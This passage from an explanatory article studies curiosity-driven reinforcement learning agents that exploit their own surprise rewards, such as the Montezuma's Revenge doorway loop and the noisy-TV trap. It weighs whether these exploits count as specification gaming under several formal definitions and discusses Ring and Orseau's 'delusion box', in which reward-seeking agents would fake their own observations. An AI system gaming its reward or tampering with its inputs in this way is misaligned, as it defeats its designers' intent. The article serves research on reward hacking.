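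Agents without a bonus could not learn a larger DoorKey map. State counting succeeded there in four of ten runs without GRM and six with it. But in RedBlueDoors, adding GRM reduced state counting's successes from ten runs to seven. The choice of bonus and map affected success at least as much as the guarantee did.

#### An agent with no task

Policy invariance protects a task reward. Without one, every policy earns a task return of zero, so all are equally good. A bonus that preserves this tie gives the agent no lasting reason to explore or do anything else. Policy invariance would not have helped the curiosity-only agents that played Pong or Bank Heist, because any form of it that stopped their exploits would also have removed their only reason to act.

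A policy-invariant bonus also leaves flaws in the task reward in place. If the best way to earn points in Montezuma's Revenge is to stay in the treasure room collecting gems forever, that remains the best policy with the bonus. The other remedies don't change the task reward either.

The table compares remedies for exploits that earn curiosity reward. Its last column is mostly inferred from the reward formulas, because the noise experiments did not test learnable glitches.

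| Remedy | Noise the agent cannot affect | Noise the agent triggers | Learnable glitches and loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-dynamics features | Filtered from the reward, but still visible to the policy | Still attractive | Pay until the model learns them |
| Random network distillation | Harmless if the screens are familiar; endless new images still cause problems | Fades with few pictures; endless images can trap the agent | Pay until they are familiar |
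| Episodic reachability | Should earn little if the network judges distance correctly | Stopped the firing habit; endless images may defeat it | Can pay again in every episode |
| Learning progress | Little effect in the maze test | Smallest loss in MountainCar | Pay while predictions improve, and possibly again after forgetting |
| Ensemble disagreement | Fades once the models agree | Mixed results | Pay until the models agree |
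| Aleatoric uncertainty estimation | Fades once the variance estimate is accurate | Worked in its developers' tests; large loss in MountainCar | Pay until learned, unless the model mistakes them for noise |
| Curiosity in Hindsight | Removed in the maze test | Removed in the maze test | Pay until the model learns them |
| Policy-invariant bonus | Cannot change the best policy for a task | Cannot change the best policy for a task | Cannot change the best policy for a task; no use without one |

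## Whether exploiting one's own surprise is specification gaming

The agent that moved back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge earned the curiosity reward its formula specified. Whether it was gaming that formula depends on what the formula was for. On a literal view it wasn't, because its designers rewarded surprise and the agent found it. On a learning view, surprise only stands in for exploring the environment or learning about it. An agent that repeats a random loop and learns nothing is then gaming the reward, but an agent that exploits a real glitch it can learn is not. On a task view, only the game's goal matters, so anything that distracts the agent from it counts as gaming.

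### What the reward was supposed to achieve

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming in terms of the intended outcome, so the literal view works only if the designers intended nothing beyond surprise. Burda and colleagues intended more. In the 54-environment study, they wrote that they wanted a reward related to "how informative the transition was", and they used prediction error to provide it. They also described the attraction to randomness as a limitation of their method. Their wider aim was to train agents in many environments without task rewards and so improve performance on some task of interest.

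The literal view does fit when researchers are testing a learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that these researchers want to know whether the algorithm can maximise the objective it receives, so an agent that finds a loophole is a good sign. An agent that stops at the maze television shows that its learning algorithm works, even though the agent is useless for exploring mazes.

The learning and task views often disagree about the cases:

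| Case | If curiosity stands in for learning | If only the game or goal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway loop in Montezuma's Revenge | Gaming: the crossing stays random | Gaming: fewer points than without curiosity |
| Firing at walls in DeepMind Lab | Gaming in practice: the model never learned to predict the result | Mixed: firing wasted time, but the agent scored slightly above the one without curiosity in the harder mazes |
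| Driving in and out of mazes in Bank Heist | Gaming: the model could not predict where banks would appear | Not gaming: the score rose |
| Bowling for the scoreboard | Unclear: the flashing may be learnable | Not gaming: the score rose |
| Long rallies in Pong | Not gaming while the rallies still improved the model | No verdict: the agent played both sides |
| Watching the water in Pokémon Red | Gaming: the animation repeats | Gaming: the agent stayed in the first town |

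Bank Heist is the clearest disagreement, because a researcher who looked only at the score would have called the run a success.

Under the learning view, we can test for gaming by checking whether the reward fades as the agent gains experience. But the result depends on the agent's model as well as the environment. If the model were good enough to predict what a shot does to a wall, firing would earn reward only for a while, and we would call it exploration. The same behaviour can therefore count as gaming for one agent but not for another.

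### The boat that went in circles

The boat in Coast Runners is a useful comparison because its circling had nothing to do with surprise. Krakovna and colleagues trace the circling to *reward shaping*, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal. The reward for hitting green blocks changed the best policy from racing to circling.

A curiosity bonus added to a game score has the same purpose as those green blocks, which is to help the agent find a task reward it would otherwise rarely reach. Krakovna and colleagues count auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment as parts of the task specification. By that standard, the curiosity bonus and the sticky actions in Montezuma's Revenge were both part of the specification, and combining them produced the doorway loop. Researchers had assumed that the game was predictable enough for curiosity to lead the agent further into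 it, but the sticky actions made that assumption false at the doorways.

If three blocks give the boat 3 points on its first lap, they also give it 3 points on its thousandth. A prediction-error agent on the same course would instead earn less with each lap as its model learned where the blocks were, unless something about the lap stayed random. A better model would therefore have stopped a curious boat from circling a predictable course, but it would not have changed what the point-collecting boat did.

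Not every improvement in learning helps, though. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. In a curious agent, a better forward model removes the reward from learnable exploits, while a better policy-learning method finds and repeats whatever still earns reward. If an environment contains real randomness, improving both would leave the agent with fewer exploits but make it pursue the random ones more persistently.

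### Definitions with two rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare two reward functions, typically a *proxy* that the agent maximises and a *true reward* that reflects what the designer wants. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the returns that a policy $\pi$ can expect under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

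$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi') .$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the return under one and lower it under the other. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it does better by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms, so this pair is hackable. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.

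An agent trained only on curiosity has no task reward. If we represent this as a task reward of zero everywhere, all policies tie, so curiosity can't reverse their ranking. Skalse and colleagues note that a constant reward is unhackable with respect to any other, and they regard such cases as uninteresting. This seems to support the literal view only because we set the true reward to zero. If the true reward is instead the number of rooms an agent discovers, curiosity can wrongly rank pacing at a doorway above walking on into new rooms. The definition takes the true reward as given, so we can't use it to determine what a curiosity reward was for.

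The definition is also very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one gives all policies the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. No practical curiosity reward ranks policies exactly as a game's score does, so under the theorem's conditions all of them are hackable with respect to the score. This holds whether the agent finds 22 rooms or gets stuck between two. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice.

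The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A curiosity reward depends on everything the agent has seen, because the agent's model keeps learning. We could freeze the model and compare policies at that point, but their ranking would change during training. At first, walking into an unseen room might earn more than repeatedly crossing a doorway, but it might earn less once the room was familiar.

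#### A comparison with acting at random

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) introduced a definition that comes closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that some reference policy encounters. Hacking then means that the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as

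$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) ,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $\tilde r$ the proxy, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ the best policy for the proxy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy acts at random and the true reward is how much of a maze the agent covers. In DeepMind Lab, the forward-prediction agent scored 72 for coverage and the agent without any reward scored 191. These scores satisfy the inequality if we accept a trained policy as a substitute for the best one. The training history also fits the curve Skalse and colleagues use to illustrate hacking, in which the true reward rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Savinov and colleagues saw coverage rise and then fall while the curiosity reward kept growing.

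The definition is harder to apply to Montezuma's Revenge. A random agent scores so rarely there that its points hardly vary, and a correlation can't be measured without variation. The problem is worse for an agent with no task reward, because correlation with a constant is undefined. Burda and colleagues suggest that exploring may have had little to do with scoring in games such as Ice Hockey, where curious agents did badly. If so, curiosity was never a proxy for points in those games, and the poor results don't count as hacking.

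#### Calling every distraction reward hacking

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues call it "reward hacking" when an agent pursues its curiosity reward at the expense of playing the game properly. They count the agent that jumped over skulls in Montezuma's Revenge, as well as agents in MiniGrid's FourRooms map. Nearly all the FourRooms agents with an added bonus earned less task reward than the agent without one, and maps of their movements showed that some kept searching rooms that did not contain the goal.

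This is a sensible way to judge an agent that has a task, but a change in behaviour is weak evidence of a trade between two rewards. The maximum-entropy agent that ignored the blue door in RedBlueDoors shows the difficulty. It had the highest divergence in the study, yet its bonus had a weight of only 0.000001. With six possible actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the largest discounted total it could add is

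$$0.000001 \times \frac{\ln 6}{1-0.99} \approx 0.00018 ,$$

while a good run through these maps earns a task reward of around 0.9. An agent that gave up the task for the bonus would have made a terrible trade. Across the four maps, the behaviour actually differed most where the bonus had the lowest weight and least where it had the highest.

A tiny bonus can still steer an agent that has not yet found the goal, especially if the software rescales small rewards during training. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest instead that the agent avoided the blue door because opening it earned a reward only when the red door was already open. Either way, the agent seems to have failed to learn the task, rather than learned it and then preferred the bonus.

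They also conclude that reward hacking made some final policies better and others worse. If "reward hacking" means pursuing a bonus at the task's expense, it can't describe a change that improved play. "Influence of the bonus" would be more accurate for the better policies.

### An agent that values knowledge

The learning view assumes that an agent could, in principle, be rewarded only for gaining knowledge. A small body of theory describes agents that come close to this. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent that aims to explore its world fully and needs no rewards from a teacher. The agent builds on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every program that might be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight.

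The same year, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what such agents would do if they could alter their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to replace its observations, including the reward they contain.

They compared four agents:

- A reward-seeking agent would program the box to display the maximum reward of 1. If its average reward without the box is $\bar r$, it does so at the latest when it puts the probability that the box exists above $1/(2-\bar r)$. With an average reward of 0.5, that is about 67 per cent.
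- A goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by its observations. It would use the box to display those observations whenever that was quicker than achieving the goal in the world.
- A prediction-seeking agent earns reward for every correct prediction, so it would make the box show something completely predictable.
- A knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent starts with a weight $\rho(q)$ for every program $q$ that might be its environment. An observation rules out the programs that would have produced something else. Its value for a history of actions and observations $h$ is

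$$u(h) = -\rho(h) = -\sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} \rho(q) ,$$

so the agent does better the more weight it rules out. It counts this value at a fixed distance in the future, which makes it plan for what it will eventually know.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that possible worlds without a delusion box have a total weight of 0.4, and that three worlds with a box have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the last being the real world. When the agent switches on the box, it learns that the box exists, which rules out the worlds without one and leaves a total weight of 0.6. Using the box again rules out nothing, because the agent would see whatever it had programmed the box to show in all three remaining worlds. If the agent observes its environment directly instead, it can rule out the other two worlds and reduce the total weight to 0.1.

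In an interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau put the idea more simply. An agent can fake a reward by manipulating its environment, but it can't give itself new knowledge this way because it already knows what it is putting there. He thought, without being certain, that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the interview.)

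The channel button on the maze television, like the delusion box, let an agent change what it saw. The agent could keep surprising itself by pressing the button, and it was rewarded whether or not it learned anything from the surprises.

#### Noise that looks like knowledge

Orseau's 2011 agent has the same weakness. He admitted in the interview that it works only in deterministic environments and might stare at a detuned television forever. The agent considers only programs without randomness, so it must treat each sequence of coin tosses as the output of a different program. After ten tosses, it has ruled out all but one of 1,024 possible sequences, but the next toss still rules out half of the remaining programs, which the agent counts as learning.

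In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) describe a knowledge-seeking agent that considers random environments as well as deterministic ones. They report that it does not mistake noise for information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

A reward for surprise can rise while a reward for information falls to zero, as an example with two hypotheses shows. A button either always shows picture A or shows A or B at random with equal probability, and an agent considers these two hypotheses equally likely. Before the first press, the agent expects B with probability 0.25. Its expected surprise is 0.81 bits, and its expected information gain about which hypothesis is right is 0.31 bits. Once the agent has seen B, it knows the button is random, so every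 later press has an expected surprise of 1 bit but gives it no information about the hypotheses.

Orseau also expected the new agent to move between sources of information instead of staying with one for too long. An agent that did this in Montezuma's Revenge would cross a doorway until it understood the delay and then go elsewhere.

#### What practical agents lack

These results depend on assumptions that no agent playing Atari games meets. The agent needs a list of possible environments that includes the real one. Orseau and colleagues use a list of all computable environments, including random ones. The agents in the 54-environment study used a network that received only the last four frames, so no setting of the network could describe every environment correctly.

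The theoretical agents also update their beliefs exactly and use their whole history. An exact learner would permanently lose interest in a glitch once it became familiar, but neural networks learn by small adjustments and can forget, as in the game James Bond.

Another problem is that Ring and Orseau don't assume a computer could run their agents. They explain that only an incomputable agent can be guaranteed to find the best strategy. Their agents compare all possible futures before acting, so a knowledge-seeking agent can work out in advance that more static won't help. A practical agent mostly learns which actions were rewarded in the past.

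The theoretical case that a knowledge-seeking agent would avoid the delusion box has limits. Ring and Orseau mostly offer informal arguments rather than proofs, and their statement about this agent covers only a version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly in the end. Experiments also came slowly. The 2013 paper included toy examples, but *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) still described the field as having many theorems and no empirical study of how the agents behave. It then tested several of these agents in small grid worlds.

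### Whether a bug has any special attraction

These reward formulas don't distinguish bugs from features. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to learn the whole program that generates its observations, including the programmers' mistakes. It would learn that a key reappears, or that the game takes a key by mistake, as facts about how the game works. Once it had learned either fact, it would have no reason to return except to reach something else.

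A prediction-error agent may find bugs that give it high reward, such as ones that depend on hidden memory, but other bugs give it very little. If a bug freezes the picture, the next frame is easy to predict, and the agent would soon get more reward elsewhere, provided it could still leave. The theoretical agent of Orseau and colleagues would avoid a permanent freeze for a different reason, since being trapped would stop it from learning anything more.

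Agents that pursue a task reward can break software too. Skalse and colleagues mention a 2021 study in which an agent controlling Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated runner, learned to cartwheel, moving so much faster than earlier agents that it broke the simulator. Optimizing hard for any objective can lead an agent into conditions that programmers didn't test. This may explain more of the reported glitches than an attraction to glitches does.

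### Why curiosity so often led to points

Curiosity often worked, and that is the best argument against treating it as an objective that agents inevitably game. In the 54-environment study, agents with inverse-dynamics features scored more points than a random agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, or about 36 of 48. If curious agents were equally likely to do better or worse than random in each game, the probability of a result this good would be less than one in a thousand. But random play is a low standard in many Atari games, and the percentage doesn't show how large the gains were.

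In Super Mario Bros., the agent that discovered 11 levels also found secret rooms and defeated bosses. OpenAI says the game suits curiosity especially well, because the agent can't predict the details of an area it has never seen and new areas lie further along the route. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the first level and then moved them to others, still with only curiosity reward. The earlier training helped considerably on the second level. It helped less on the third, which has a night-time colour scheme, and only agents with inverse-dynamics features benefited there.

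Curiosity also helped when the agents received points. In a preliminary test on five Atari games with rare rewards, Burda and colleagues added a curiosity bonus with an untuned weight of 0.01, and four of the five scores improved.

#### Two explanations

Burda and colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that game designers use new sights to guide players towards points. They compare these designers with architects, urban planners and gardeners.

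The Breakout results partly support this. OpenAI reports that the agent's curiosity reward spiked early in training when it saw a new arrangement of bricks, and again when it first completed the level after several hours. Both events also bring points. But curiosity also gives the agent a reason to stay alive, and survival alone is enough for a high score.

If the designers' arrangement of new sights matters most, curiosity should do badly in a game whose rooms have been shuffled so that the most varied scenery lies away from the goal. If survival matters more, shuffling the rooms should do little harm, but starting each life in an unfamiliar place should do a lot of harm. The 54-environment study included neither comparison. Both explanations probably apply to some games, and they could also work together.

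#### Places without a helpful designer

In either case, the success of curious agents in games depends on how the games are built, and it may not carry over to an environment where nobody has placed new sights on the way to the goal. The DeepMind Lab mazes came close to such an environment, because the variety of the walls was unrelated to the goal's location. The forward-prediction agent got stuck beside those walls.

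The robot simulations are less informative. The four-legged Roboschool ant learned something like walking from curiosity alone, even though no designer had arranged a series of discoveries along its track. But Burda and colleagues had trouble measuring this, because the usual score counts progress along the track and a curious ant can walk in any direction. Moving changes what the ant sees, so curiosity may be a reasonable way to learn basic movement even where it is a poor way to reach a particular destination.

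Outdoors, much of what is hard to predict has nothing to do with what a person wants done. A robot rewarded for prediction error could learn a lot at first and then spend its time on whatever stayed unpredictable.

Novelty arranged by a human designer does not always lead an agent to the experimenter's goal either. OpenAI compares the agent trapped by random events to a gambler at a slot machine. Slot machine designers arrange surprises to keep people playing. The explanation of Burda and colleagues therefore depends on a designer who arranges the novelty and wants the player to reach the same goal as the experimenter.

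### What the designer could have written instead

A designer who wants something more specific than surprise can often build that goal into the reward. To get an agent to cover a map, the designer can reward it for reaching new coordinates, as Whidden's later Pokémon Red project did. If the aim is a high score, the curiosity reward needs to shrink enough, or cancel out, once the agent can find points without it.

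If the aim is to learn how the environment works, the designer can record the results of a varied set of actions in advance, including ones the agent rarely chooses, and test how well the model predicts them. An agent watching the television might earn curiosity reward for days without improving its score on this test. The test set must not consist mostly of random events, since no model could get better at predicting those. The test would reveal the problem even if nobody knew what the agent was exploiting, but using it as the reward would require access to places the agent had not yet reached.

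Ady and colleagues propose a larger change, based on the kind of curiosity a reader of a detective story feels about how a stain got on a wall. They separate the moment when a question arises from the moment when it is answered. They contrast this curiosity with exploring to relieve boredom or seek stimulation, which is much closer to what a prediction-error reward encourages.

One proof of concept used an agent in a simple grid world with built-in places that trigger curiosity and targets that satisfy it. The agent went towards its current target and also learned over time to return to the places where curiosity arose, much as a reader goes back to a bookshop for another book.

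If the reward stopped once the agent had its answer, many repetitive loops would end, because an agent that had found out what was behind a door would have no reason to open it again. Loops driven by randomness are harder to prevent. At the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent could treat each crossing as a new question about whether its next step will go through, and earn a reward for each answer. To avoid the loop, it would have to recognise that the question is the same each time and that another answer would not help it predict the next crossing.
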